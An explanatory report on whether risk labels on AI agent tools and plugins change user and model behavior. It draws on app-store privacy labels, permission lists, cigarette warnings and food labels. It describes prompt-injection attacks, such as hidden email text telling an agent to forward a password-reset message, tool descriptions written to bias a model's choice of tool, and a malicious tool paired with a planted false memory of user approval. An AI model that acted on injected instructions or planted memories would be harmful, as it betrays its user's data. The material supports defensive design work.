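# Do risk labels on AI agent tools and plugins change user behavior?

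## What a risk label on an agent tool is

A risk label on an AI agent tool is a standardized mark that indicates how risky the tool is before someone decides whether to use it. It may be a badge beside a plugin's name, a grade on a marketplace page, or machine-readable data that users don't see. Platforms have begun adding these labels because AI agents now act on people's accounts and computers, often through tools that outside developers wrote.

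### Agents, tools and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, and a tool is a single function that the agent can call. For example, an assistant that can search the user's email, send email, and run code on the user's computer has three tools. Without tools, the model could draft a reply but not send it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) says that tools define an agent's "action space", the set of things it can do in the world. It separates tools that only read, such as email search, from tools that change something outside the agent, such as sending email. A tool that runs code is harder to label because the label has to cover almost anything a computer can do.

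Tools usually come in packages. A connector is a package that links an agent to an outside service, so an email connector would include both the search tool and the sending tool. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls these links apps and distributes them inside plugins. A skill is also a package, but it consists of a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. According to the Agent Skills documentation, the agent first loads only the skill's name and description, then reads the full instructions when a task seems to match. A skill for tidying an inbox can therefore have a harmless-looking description and still contain a script that does damage.

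Many connectors rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets small programs called servers offer tools to agents. The current version came out on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each server supplies a name, a description and an input format for every tool. The client, the program that runs the agent, passes these to the model, which picks the tool to call. The specification's chapter *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The Model Context Protocol overview states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its principles of consent.

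The reason to want a human there is prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act against its user. Suppose a stranger sends the user an email with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the stranger's email with the rest and may carry out the instruction, because language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

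In a March blog post, the maintainers of Model Context Protocol (2026) argue that a tool's risk depends on what other tools the assistant has, which is a problem for labeling tools one at a time. Their example is an email search tool. An assistant that can only search may read an email containing malicious instructions, but it has no way to send data to the attacker. If it can also send email, or run code with internet access, the attacker can use it to steal data.

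### Installing, switching on, approving

A user can see a risk label when installing a tool, switching it on, or approving one of its actions. Installation normally happens once. In Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, a user picks a connector from a directory, reviews its description and capabilities, clicks to connect it, and signs in to the outside account. On team and enterprise plans, an owner has to enable the connector first, so the person who weighs the risk at installation may never use the tool. Switching on happens later and more often. According to Anthropic's help page, the user toggles a connected service on for a particular conversation. Approval comes last, when the client pauses the agent so the user can approve or reject a specific action, such as sending a particular message to a particular address.

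When a user installs a tool, nobody can say what the agent will eventually try to do with it. By the time the user is asked to approve an action, the proposed action is on the screen, so a label saying that the tool can send email adds little to a request that already shows the email. A general label can therefore contribute the most at installation, when users also have the least idea what to do with it.

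The later chances to see a label can also disappear. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking every time, to automatically approving reads or low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions". A user who chooses the last setting gets no further approval requests for the actions it covers, so they would not see a label on those requests. According to the MCP maintainers, most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions afterwards.

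### Labels, warnings, permissions and restrictions

A risk label describes a tool and stays in place whether or not anything is about to go wrong. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* distinguishes notices, which inform people about a thing and leave the judgment to them, from warnings, which alert people to a hazard so that they act at once to avoid it. Most labels would count as notices. The framework also places security messages on a scale from passive, like an icon that changes color, to active, like a dialog that blocks all work until the user responds. The categories overlap, and a red badge that appears at the moment of installation is partly a notice and partly a warning.

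A permission is a decision made in advance about when the agent may act, such as letting it search freely but requiring it to ask before sending. An enforced restriction is a limit that software imposes. When an organization's owner sets the sending tool to "Blocked" in Claude, the agent cannot use that tool, even if instructions injected through an email persuade it to try.

Labels, permission prompts and restrictions differ in what happens when the user isn't paying attention. An ignored label has no effect. A permission prompt blocks an action only until a distracted user clicks "allow", while a restriction stays in place. Cranor reports that specialists regard warnings as a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot remove, and the same reasoning applies even more strongly to labels.

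In working products, these devices depend on one another. ChatGPT's option to allow low-risk actions requires actions to be sorted by risk first. OpenAI's help page says an action, such as sending an email, may need extra review when it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. A permission depends on this grading even if no user ever sees the grade. Permissions and restrictions are already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set boundaries on what the agent can reach and 15 ask for approval while it runs. A drop in accidents can be credited to a new label only if these other controls are ruled out as the cause.

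### Three readers

Both users and clients read risk labels, and a client uses them as inputs to rules. One kind of label made for clients is the tool annotation, a machine-readable statement by a tool's developer, such as "read-only". A client might skip the approval request for a search tool marked read-only but show one for a tool that sends messages. The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a developer can mark a destructive tool as harmless.

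Software can act on a label even earlier. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) assigned each of 6,108 tools one of five risk levels and used the levels to reorder the shortlist of tools that an agent receives for a task. A risky tool that drops off the shortlist goes unused without the user or the model having rejected it.

The model is the third reader, and a tool's description can sway its choice. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of tools that did the same thing and differed only in their descriptions. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because models favored whichever tool came first. When one description gained a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and urging its use, GPT-4.1 correctly used that tool in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. GPT-4.1 is an old model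 by now, but the text that can sway a model's choice still comes from the tool's own developer.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested whether a label can also make models more cautious. The test used a malicious tool that posed as a system status check and stole data when an ordinary request triggered it. With no label, models failed to refuse the attack in 90.6% of runs. That figure fell to 9.4% when a label told the model to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and not to call it if the code was unreadable. It rose to 61.7% when the agent's memory also held a false record that the user had approved the tool. In that case, GLM could follow the label, while DeepSeek and MiniMax gave more weight to the memory.

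These effects are large, but the label was closer to an order than to a grade. A placeholder of the same length had almost no effect, and a short label with only an instruction to check the tool's origin had a much weaker one. Han's result is good evidence that a model will follow a protective instruction attached to a tool, but weak evidence that a badge reading "high risk" would have the same effect. Han treats even the strong label as a soft gate that cannot replace permissions or sandboxing (running code in a sealed-off environment).

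### From noticing to choosing

For a label to work on a human reader, that person has to notice it, understand it, believe it, and then choose differently. These four steps shorten Cranor's framework, which she offers as a checklist rather than a strict sequence because people skip and repeat steps.

Designers tend to overlook failures at the first step because the label is visible on the screen. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the browser's lock icon. Understanding the label is no easier, since a user who sees "high risk" on the sending tool has to grasp that the agent might send something the user never asked for, rather than, for instance, that the email service is unreliable. The user also has to know what to do about the risk, so Cranor wants warnings to include specific instructions.

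Whether users believe a risk label depends on what has happened with tools that carried it before. If a search tool has had a red badge for a year without incident, users will probably take a red badge on a code tool less seriously. Even users who believe the label may still use the tool because their work is due and no safer tool can do the job.

Losses at each step compound. If, for illustration, half of all users notice a label, half of those understand it, and half of those believe it, only one user in eight gets as far as deciding whether to act on it. It matters where a label fails, because a bigger badge won't help if people already see the label but don't believe it.

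The other two readers, clients and models, have different weak points. A client uses the label only if it has code to do so, and its designers decide which sources it trusts. A model receives the label as part of its input, so it rarely misses it. The problem is more often what the model believes, as Han's false memory showed.

### Concern, choice and harm

Researchers can measure a label's effect in three ways, some of which give stronger evidence than others. The easiest is to ask people how worried they are or what they would do. Stated concern is weak evidence because people can express it without giving anything up. Schaffhauser (2014), in *Research*, reported on an experiment at Brigham Young University in which people said they cared about keeping their computers secure and then routinely ignored security warnings.

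The gap between intentions and behavior also appears outside computing. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, reviewed studies of health and other behavior and found that medium-to-large changes in intentions bring only small-to-medium changes in behavior. Self-reports also overstate the link. In one meta-analysis the review cites, people's intentions and their sense of control over the behavior explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behavior, but only 20% when researchers measured behavior objectively.

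A change in choice, such as fewer people installing the labeled tool or more of them refusing the request to send, is better evidence. It still doesn't show that harm fell, because a user who rejects the sending tool may let the assistant run code that sends the email anyway. Han saw models make a similar substitution. When the label was on a harmless tool, they did the same job with shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. When the task required the malicious tool, the label sharply reduced the share of runs in which the attack fully succeeded, but 76.1% of runs still showed what Han calls local leakage.

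In a conference talk, Cranor described a project that monitored home Windows computers, with about 200 active participants, and compared each computer's condition with its owner's account of looking after it. Owners who engaged more with security did not always have more secure computers.

This ranking assumes that the studies are equally well run. If a platform adds a label and tightens its default permissions in the same month, a drop in stolen emails is weak evidence that the label worked, and a randomized experiment on choices would be stronger evidence. Harm from agent tools is also hard to count, since a stolen password may be discovered long after the theft or never. So a well-run test of real choices will often be the best evidence available.

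### Judging a labeling scheme

Four questions, then, bear on any labeling scheme: whether the label changed decisions, who assigned it, on what criteria, and how it failed.

Who assigned the label matters largely because assigners differ in knowledge and motive. A tool's developer knows the code best and has the most to gain from a mild label. A platform may want many tools in its marketplace. An outside certifier depends on the fees or the authority of whoever appoints it. A label can also be a scanner verdict, assigned by software that inspects the tool, and its usefulness then depends on what the scanner can detect.

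Criteria matter because "risk" can refer to different properties. One scheme might grade a tool by what it can do, another by who made it, and a third by whether an inspection found malicious code. An honest, well-written tool for sending email would rate as risky under the first scheme and clean under the third. Both grades could be correct, and a user who sees only the word "low" or "high" cannot tell which property was graded.

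Risk labels can fail in several ways. Label inflation occurs when so many tools carry the same grade that it no longer distinguishes them. A label is miscalibrated when its stated risk does not match how often, or how badly, the labeled tools do harm. A label can also go stale. MCP allows a server to change its tools after installation, so a connector that a user approved for searching email may later be able to send it too, while the label still describes the earlier version.

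## Privacy labels and permission lists in app stores

In smartphone app stores, as in a directory of connectors, outside developers write the products, a platform lists them, and users decide whether to let each one access their messages, contacts or location. The stores show users two kinds of standardized notice when they make this decision. A permission list shows what an app will be able to access, while a privacy label shows what data the developer says the app collects. Permission lists came first, but there is better evidence on how privacy labels affect real choices, because researchers could track downloads of thousands of apps as the labels appeared.

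### Labels that developers fill in

Apple launched its privacy labels on December 14, 2020, and from then on developers had to fill one in to release a new version of an app. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) describes the label's three groups of data. "Data Used to Track You" covers data that the app shares with other companies, such as advertising networks. "Data Linked to You" covers data that identifies the user but stays with the company, and "Data Not Linked to You" covers data that is generally combined into larger statistics. The label lists types of data, such as location or contacts, under these headings. It appears below the ratings and reviews on the app's page, and users have to tap it to see the individual items and most of the purposes the data is used for.

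Google followed with a similar label called Data Safety in 2022 (on July 20, according to Bian and colleagues). Its form also covers security practices. Developers supply the answers in both stores.

Neither label grades risk. A map app and a flashlight app may both declare that they collect location data, and the user has to work out that only the map app needs it. The labels are notices in Cranor's sense, and their criteria cover data practices, not malicious or badly written code.

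Bian and colleagues examined the privacy labels of 6,344 popular apps and found that 60% declared collecting data to track users, the most serious category on Apple's label. Someone who wanted to avoid tracking may well have struggled to find an alternative.

### The effect on downloads

App downloads change for many reasons besides privacy labels. They soared during the first lockdowns of 2020, for example. So when Bian and colleagues compared an app's iPhone downloads before and after its label appeared, they used its Android version as a control. The two versions offer much the same service and probably collect similar data, but only iPhone users saw a label, since Google had none at the time.

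Invented numbers help explain the calculation, which is known as difference-in-differences. Suppose an app gets 1,000 downloads a week on each platform before a label appears on the iPhone version. Afterwards, the Android version gets 1,200 and the iPhone version gets 1,032. Since the Android version grew by 20% without a label, the iPhone version would presumably have reached 1,200 without one too. The label's estimated effect is therefore a fall of 168 downloads, or 14%, even though iPhone downloads rose by 3%. This estimate depends on the assumption that downloads of both versions would have grown at the same rate without the label. Bian and colleagues show that total downloads on the two platforms followed very similar paths before the policy.

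The study covered 7,692 apps available on both platforms, with weekly estimates of downloads and revenue from January 2020 to August 2021. Apple tied each label to the app's next update, so the labels appeared at different times. In the first two weeks, 300 to 500 apps a day published one, and the pace dropped below 100 a day during early 2021. This staggering helps separate the effect of the labels from events that hit every iPhone app in the same week, because those events fall at different times relative to each app's label.

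Among apps that published a label, weekly iPhone downloads fell by 14% relative to Android, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15%. Both figures are regression coefficients on a logarithmic scale, and converting them exactly gives about 13% and 14%. The margin of error is wide, and the data are compatible with a fall in downloads of roughly 6% to 20%.

Downloads of apps that declared tracking fell by about 10 percentage points more than those of other apps, whose decline was too small to distinguish from zero. Apps that collected data for advertising, analytics or personalization tended to lose more downloads, but collecting data to make the app function had no clear effect. People seem to have reacted less when an app was hard to replace. Apps in the top tenth of their category by market share lost about 8% of their downloads, compared with 14% for the rest.

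Bian and colleagues tested whether the update, rather than the label that came with it, had put people off. They repeated the analysis with each app's first update after December 14, 2019, a year before labels existed, and found no effect. They also found no effect when they moved the label dates back by one or two years.

Downloads of the apps that collected the most data fell by about 20% in the United States and Canada and 12% in the United Kingdom, but the researchers found no strong reaction to such apps in Germany, Italy or South Korea.

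It is less clear whether the labels led people to switch to apps that collect less data. If they had, those apps should have gained downloads. In the American sample, the quarter of apps that collect the least data saw no significant change. Apps that collect little data did gain downloads in a smaller sample of 1,284 apps available in all ten countries studied, but those estimates are imprecise. The labels may therefore have discouraged some downloads without leading many people to apps that collect less data.

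### Apple's tracking prompt

On April 26, 2021, Apple also began requiring apps to ask permission, in a pop-up window, before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt appeared only on iPhones, and the study's data continue for another four months. For an app that published its label in late December, roughly half of the weeks counted as "after the label" also come after the prompt. In the invented example, the label might have reduced downloads by 100 and the prompt by 68, and the estimated effect of the label would still be the whole 14%.

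Although users see the prompt after installing an app, it could still affect downloads through advertising. Many apps buy ads to attract new users, and Jin (2023), in her discussion of *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy*, notes that the prompt made it harder to work out which ads had led to which results. If developers responded by advertising less to iPhone users, downloads would fall even if nobody read a label. Apps that rely on tracking would probably suffer most, and those are the same apps that lost the most in the study. The larger fall among intrusive apps could therefore have come from people reading the labels or from reduced advertising.

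Jin asked how much of the label's measured effect came from the prompt. She was also puzzled that few labels changed, since developers should start collecting less data if users punish collection so heavily. In each quarter that Bian and colleagues tracked, between 1% and 2.6% of apps changed their labels. Rebuilding a business around less data may cost too much, or the headline figure may overstate how much the labels mattered to users.

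Bian and colleagues discuss the prompt in an appendix about investors and treat it as an event that made the same information more visible. Share prices of companies with apps started to drop around 40 days after their labels came out, but almost immediately after the prompt took effect. The paper does not re-estimate the labels' overall effect on downloads using only data from before April 26, which would have been the simplest test. The main regression does allow iPhone and Android downloads to diverge at a steady rate, but that cannot account for a sudden change in one week.

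The timing of the fall suggests that the labels had some effect of their own. Among apps that collect a lot of data, the iPhone version's share of downloads dropped as soon as the label appeared, which for most apps was months before the prompt. In slides on the paper, Bian and colleagues show this share falling from 60–61% to 57–58% for the 25% of apps that collected the most data. The gap kept widening through the end of the data. They attribute this to growing awareness of the labels, but the prompt could explain it just as well.

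A separate study of the prompt gives some support to their view. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared apps on both stores over the 18 months around the prompt's introduction. The latest version, from June 2026, reports no meaningful change in user engagement. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of the prompt, because the study measured engagement by the number of reviews, which can hold steady while downloads fall.

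The labels probably reduced downloads, but the 14% is best read as the combined effect of the labels and anything else that changed only on iPhones in 2021. An experiment could separate the two. In *The Demand for Data Privacy*, Bian, Ma and Tang (2025) registered a plan to show people a fictitious app with a full privacy policy, a privacy label or a tracking prompt, then measure what they understood and whether they would download it. They planned five waves of 600 people each. The registration, last updated in May 2025, gives no results.

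### Rankings, and developers who choose their moment

Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found a far smaller effect using a different measure, app rank. They followed the top 100 apps in each of 22 categories of Apple's store from November 2020 to June 2021 and compared each app's rank in the 30 days before and after its label appeared. Free apps that disclosed tracking fell 0.49% in rank, which is a fifth of one place for an app ranked 42nd, about the average in their sample. They found no significant effect for paid apps.

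These results don't rule out a 14% fall in downloads, because the rankings would stay the same if every app in a category lost 14%. The analysis also dropped any app that left the top 100 after its label appeared, which would hide the largest losses. Garg and Telang had no Android control group either, so their design is the weaker of the two for measuring total demand. It does help answer a narrower question that matters for risk labels, whether a bad label makes people choose a competitor. Bad labels seem to have had very little of this effect among popular apps in the first month.

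In the same study, Garg and Telang examined whether developers timed their disclosures. Apple required a label only with an app's next update, so developers could delay an embarrassing disclosure by putting off the update. Garg and Telang conclude that developers did behave strategically, though their evidence is mixed. Apps that collected contact information and user identifiers took the longest to disclose, but shopping and social networking apps, which tend to need a lot of personal data, published their labels earlier than photo and productivity apps.

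Developers could have distorted the download estimates by publishing labels in weeks when they expected few people to be looking. To check for this, Bian and colleagues left out apps that published late and, separately, treated December 14 as the start date for every app. Neither change affected the estimates much. Missing labels are a more lasting problem. By August 2021, 1,348 of their 7,692 apps had no label because the app was inactive or the developer had not provided one. A labeling rule that depends on updates will miss abandoned software, and an agent connector can keep working long after its developer stops maintaining it.

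### What users miss

Interviews with 12 Android and 12 iOS users suggest that many people do not understand the privacy labels they see, a problem that download figures cannot measure. Most participants missed critical information because they never expanded the collapsed sections that contained it. Most were also surprised by kinds of data collection that apps need not declare because Google's definitions exclude them. The sample is too small to estimate how common these mistakes are, but the interviews show how a label can fail to inform users even when the developer has answered every question correctly.

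The second mistake is harder to fix. A designer can move the important details to the front page, where users have a chance to see them. But if the form defines "collection" more narrowly than users do, they will misread the label however prominent it is. A label on an agent tool would have the same problem with a word like "read-only", which a user might take to mean "safe".

### False declarations

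Some developers give false answers when they assess their own products. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, measured how often this happened for one item on the label, the device ID, which lets advertisers recognize the same phone over time and build a profile of its owner. For 852 apps available on both Apple's and Google's stores, they recorded what each label declared in 19 countries and compared this with records from a large advertising exchange, which showed whether the app had sent device IDs. They counted an app as non-compliant if its label declared no transfer but more than 5% of its ads came with an ID.

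About 40% of the apps made a false declaration at least once on one of the two platforms. The figure was 17% on Apple's store and 33% on Google's. Lowering the 5% threshold to zero or raising it to 10% made little difference, so stray technical errors probably don't explain the result.

The sample consists of apps that sell advertising, and about three-quarters of them are games, so these percentages may not hold for app stores as a whole. In six earlier studies that Kesler and colleagues list, the share of apps with inaccurate labels ranged from 16% to 88%. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in method, since some researchers compared labels with the data that apps sent over the network and others compared them with privacy policies.

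Users would have had trouble guessing which labels to distrust, because an app's popularity and average rating did not predict whether its label was accurate. Older apps had somewhat more accurate labels. Apps were about 4 percentage points more compliant when serving users in the European Union, which may reflect the threat of fines under EU data protection law. The problem persisted over the short run, with 95% of the researchers' observations unchanged after five months.

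False labels were also profitable. Advertisers pay more to reach a phone they can recognize, and in the United States the premium on Apple devices was 74%. Kesler and colleagues estimate that sending the IDs raised non-compliant apps' advertising revenue on average by about 11% on Apple's platform and about 70% on Google's.

That comparison assumes that the honest alternative is to stop tracking. A developer could also have kept tracking and disclosed it on the label, which would have preserved the advertising revenue. Compared with that option, a developer who falsifies the label gains the downloads that an honest label would have driven away. This links the two main findings on privacy labels, because the more a label influences users, the more a developer stands to gain by falsifying it. If users did turn away from apps whose labels disclosed tracking, some of them may have ended up with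 apps that tracked them under a false label.

### Permission lists at installation

Permission lists are harder to falsify than privacy labels because the phone's operating system enforces them. If an app has not requested access to the user's contacts, the system blocks it from reading them, whatever the developer has written elsewhere. Early versions of Android showed the full list at installation, and users had to accept all of it or not install the app.

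Felt and colleagues tested whether people read and understood these lists in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012). Liu and Malkin (2022), in *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, cite it among the studies that found people paid little attention to the lists and understood them poorly. Researchers later recommended against showing permissions at installation, and smartphone platforms switched to asking when an app needs access, much as agents now ask for approval before an action. Liu and Malkin also note studies in which redesigned screens and reminders got users to engage more with permissions.

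Liu and Malkin's experiment is the closest precedent for agent plugins, since it involved third-party apps that people add to an assistant. The fictional assistant, ALVA, listened all the time instead of waiting for a phrase like "Hey Siri". The researchers built a working mock store with 18 apps, including email, a calendar and a baby monitor, and asked 214 participants to install whatever they would use if someone gave them the device. Each app's page had a section on permissions.

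The study varied how well the assistant protected its owner from the apps. In one version, every app could hear everything. In another, each app could hear only speech on its own topic, such as travel for a flight-booking app. In the third, the assistant processed speech locally and sent an app only what it needed to do its job. Participants read an explanation of one version, answered questions to check their understanding, and visited the store. They then did the same with a second version. Liu and Malkin chose this design to see what people did in a store as well as what they said about privacy.

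The table gives the average number of apps that participants installed.

| Participants and round | No protection | Topic limits | Local processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 214, first round | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| All 214, second round | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 62 who opened a permissions section, second round | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 152 who never did, second round | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

In the first round, the protections had no detectable effect on how many apps people installed. They installed as many on an assistant that shared every conversation as on one that shared almost nothing, even though they had just read about the sharing. In the second round, participants with an unprotected assistant installed significantly fewer apps than those with either form of protection.

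Liu and Malkin suggest that people first concentrated on finding interesting apps and thought about privacy only once the second version drew attention to it. Some may also have understood the first version only when they could compare it with another. Either way, the first round is the better guide to how people behave when they first open a plugin directory. The second round suggests that labels might be more effective if a directory showed them side by side, although the experiment didn't test that.

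Only 29% of participants opened the permissions section of any app. The protections mainly affected this group, and participants who never looked showed no significant differences. People who already care about privacy are more likely to look, so this does not prove that looking changed their choices. The groups were also small, with 62 people across three conditions.

Participants' answers alone would have suggested that permission information would matter to most users. About 70% of those who compared a protected version with the unprotected one preferred the protected version, and 57% of all participants gave privacy as a reason for their preference.

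The experiment has limits as a guide to agent tools. Participants' real conversations were not at risk, and those who saw two versions in a row could probably tell what the researchers were studying. All the apps came from an unnamed "third-party developer" and asked only for permissions that suited their purpose. Participants could respond to a less safe assistant by installing fewer apps, but they never had to pick out a dangerous app from harmless ones, which is what a risk label on an agent plugin would be meant to help users do.

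## Cigarette, food and energy labels

Apple's tracking prompt made it hard to tell how much privacy labels reduced app downloads. Researchers studying cigarette and food labels avoided this problem by running randomized trials, in which chance decides who sees a label, so other events should affect both groups alike. The evidence on the European Union's energy label is less clear, but the label is about thirty years old, long enough to see what happens to a graded scale as products improve.

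Every cigarette pack carries a warning, so the warnings can only persuade smokers to smoke less, not help them pick a safer brand. Food and energy grades rank competing products, which makes them a closer precedent for risk tiers on agent tools.

### Picture warnings on cigarette packs

American cigarette packs have carried the same small text warnings on the side since 1985. When the government tried to add pictures, the tobacco industry sued, and in 2012 an appeals court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration had "not provided a shred of evidence" that pictures reduce smoking. Brewer, Hall and colleagues tested picture warnings on smokers' own packs in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016).

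One trial randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to text or picture warnings on their cigarette packs for four weeks. The text group got an existing warning on the side of the pack, while the picture group got an image of a health harm, with text, covering the top half of the front and back. Participants brought an eight-day supply of cigarettes to each weekly visit, and staff stuck the labels on.

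Over the four weeks, 40% of smokers with picture warnings tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. This 1.9-point difference is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

Both results rely on smokers' own reports, which were not checked with a chemical test, and some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study. The picture warnings were bigger and more prominent than the text warnings, so a large text warning on the front of the pack might have worked just as well.

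Both groups rated the likelihood of harm at 3.4 on a five-point scale, but smokers who saw the pictures reported more fear, thought more about the harms and talked about them more often. A warning can therefore change behavior without changing what people believe about the risk, at least when they already know about it. A red badge can't remind someone of prompt injection if they have never heard of it, so the label would also have to explain the danger.

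A longer trial had a less encouraging result. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) studied daily smokers who were not ready to quit. After three months, graphic labels had made them think more about quitting but had no effect on whether they quit or how much they smoked. The choice of participants may explain much of the difference from the four-week trial, where about a quarter of the smokers had tried to quit in the month before it began. Warnings may mainly affect people who are already close to changing their behavior.

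Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. Brewer and colleagues estimate that a pack-a-day smoker could see one about 600 times a month. The review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* includes a study of smokers in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States in which the effects of text and graphic warnings partly wore off. The effects lasted longer in Canada than in the United Kingdom, so the rate of decline probably depends on the design of the warning or on what else a country does about smoking.

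### Nutrition labels in French supermarkets

In 2016, the French government was considering four nutrition labels for endorsement. Nutri-Score gives each product a grade from A to E, on a scale colored from green to dark orange. SENS marks each product with one of four colored pyramids and advice on how often to eat it. Nutri-Couleurs uses separate traffic-light colors for the amounts of nutrients such as fat and salt, and Nutri-Repère shows those amounts as bars in a single color.

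*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) compared all four labels in 60 supermarkets. The researchers randomly assigned ten stores to each label and left 20 without one. Research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products, including pizzas, pastries, bread and canned meals. The researchers applied the difference-in-differences method from the privacy label study to loyalty-card purchases, comparing six weeks of the trial with the same weeks a year earlier.

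The trial used a nutrition score that runs from −15 for the healthiest foods to +40 for the least healthy. The table shows how much each label improved the score of the average basket. It also gives survey results from some of the stores and the improvement that Crosetto and colleagues measured for the same labels in a laboratory.

| Label | Shoppers who noticed labels | Ranked three foods correctly, before and during the trial | Improvement in supermarkets (points) | Improvement in the laboratory (points) |
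|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | 48% | 56%, then 89% | 0.142 | 2.65 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 31% | 61%, then 28% | 0.115 | 1.40 |
| SENS | 46% | 65%, then 79% | 0.062 | 0.81 |
| Nutri-Repère | 37% | 61%, then 21% | 0.024 | 1.02 |

Even Nutri-Score, the best of the four, improved the average basket by only 2.5%, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.097). The effect was clearer for the healthiest third of products in each category. Their sales rose by 14%, but the average shopper had bought few of them, so the increase amounts to about one extra purchase per category for every 48 shoppers over six weeks. Sales of the least healthy third did not change significantly.

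Poor understanding doesn't explain the small effect. When interviewers asked shoppers to rank three foods by nutritional quality, 89% got the order right using Nutri-Score, compared with 56% before the trial using only the nutrition table on the back of the pack. But fewer than half of shoppers had noticed the labels on the shelves, and many of those who did presumably kept buying what they usually bought. People ranked foods much less accurately with Nutri-Couleurs, yet it came second for its effect on purchases. The differences between the labels' effects are too small to rank them with confidence, however.

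Nutri-Score had most of its effect on fresh prepared foods, where the healthiest and least healthy products differ most. It had no measurable effect on the quality of the bread people bought, where products differ little. Risk labels on tools would face the same limit. If every email connector can both search and send, they will all have the same grade, and a user who needs an email connector can't use the label to choose a safer one.

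Other food experiments also suggest that good grades attract buyers more than bad grades put them off. *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System along the Reasoning for Scientific Substantiation* describes a trial with 484 people in a university cafeteria. Customers who received Nutri-Score information were 10% more likely to buy a healthier item, but they did not buy fewer unhealthy ones and ended up with more calories. In *Labels Affect Food Choices, but in What Ways?*, participants who saw labels bought about 7.3 more products on average, most of them healthy.

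This is discouraging for risk labels, which are mainly meant to deter people. In app stores, however, bad labels seemed to reduce downloads more than good labels increased them. This may be because people buying a pastry already know it is unhealthy, whereas people choosing an app can learn from the label that it tracks them.

Manufacturers in the French trial could refuse labels on their products. Sales of unlabeled products did not change significantly, so shoppers apparently didn't take a missing label as a bad sign. If users of a tool directory behave the same way, developers of risky tools could leave the label off to avoid a bad grade without losing users, unless the platform requires one.

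### Why laboratory effects are larger

On average, the labels' effects were 17 times smaller in the supermarkets than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, people shopped for their households from a paper catalog of 290 products. They then unexpectedly had to shop again from the same catalog with labels added.

Participants had seen the unlabeled catalog minutes earlier, so the labels stood out. They also knew researchers were watching their choices, which can make people choose healthier food. In the supermarkets, shoppers had to notice the labels for themselves, among products they had often bought before. Dubois and colleagues also left out the first four weeks of the trial, partly so initial curiosity could fade.

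The catalog listed prices and participants had to buy a random selection of the products they had chosen, so hypothetical answers can't explain the gap. Even with real money, a laboratory study is evidently unrealistic if its setting directs attention to the label.

Some of the difference may come from how many products were labeled rather than from bias. Every product in the catalog had a label, but only some of those in the supermarkets did, so a mandatory scheme might have a larger effect than the one measured in the trial. The ranking of the labels was also similar in the two studies, with Nutri-Score first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both. Laboratory tests may therefore be more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting how much a design will change behavior.

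Research on restaurant menus and cigarettes shows similar gaps. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which calorie labels on menus cut meals by 18 kilocalories in laboratory and online experiments. In real restaurants, the 8-kilocalorie reduction was not statistically significant. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. According to Brewer and colleagues, pictures did better than text on 20 of 25 psychological measures, but only one experiment had measured smoking. It followed 56 smokers and found no change, though a sample that small could easily miss a real effect.

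A larger body of food research also points to small effects. In a 2020 meta-analysis by Ikonen and colleagues, nutrition labels helped people identify healthier products but only slightly changed what they chose. The correlation with healthier choices was 0.08 for labels that interpret each nutrient and 0.02 for summary grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The effects on what people ate were not statistically significant.

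Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Cadario and Chandon, covers field experiments on healthy eating, most of them in restaurants and cafeterias. Interventions that provided information had the weakest effects, those that appealed to emotions had stronger effects, and those that changed behavior directly, such as smaller portions, had the strongest. For an AI agent, the rough equivalents would be, in that order, a risk label, an alarming warning and a tighter default permission.

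A test that shows volunteers a mock plugin page with a risk badge will probably overstate the badge's effect in a real directory. The factor of 17 comes from a single comparison, though, and there is no reason to expect the same number here. The pattern was similar in Liu and Malkin's mock store, where privacy protections affected installations only on participants' second visit.

### How producers respond

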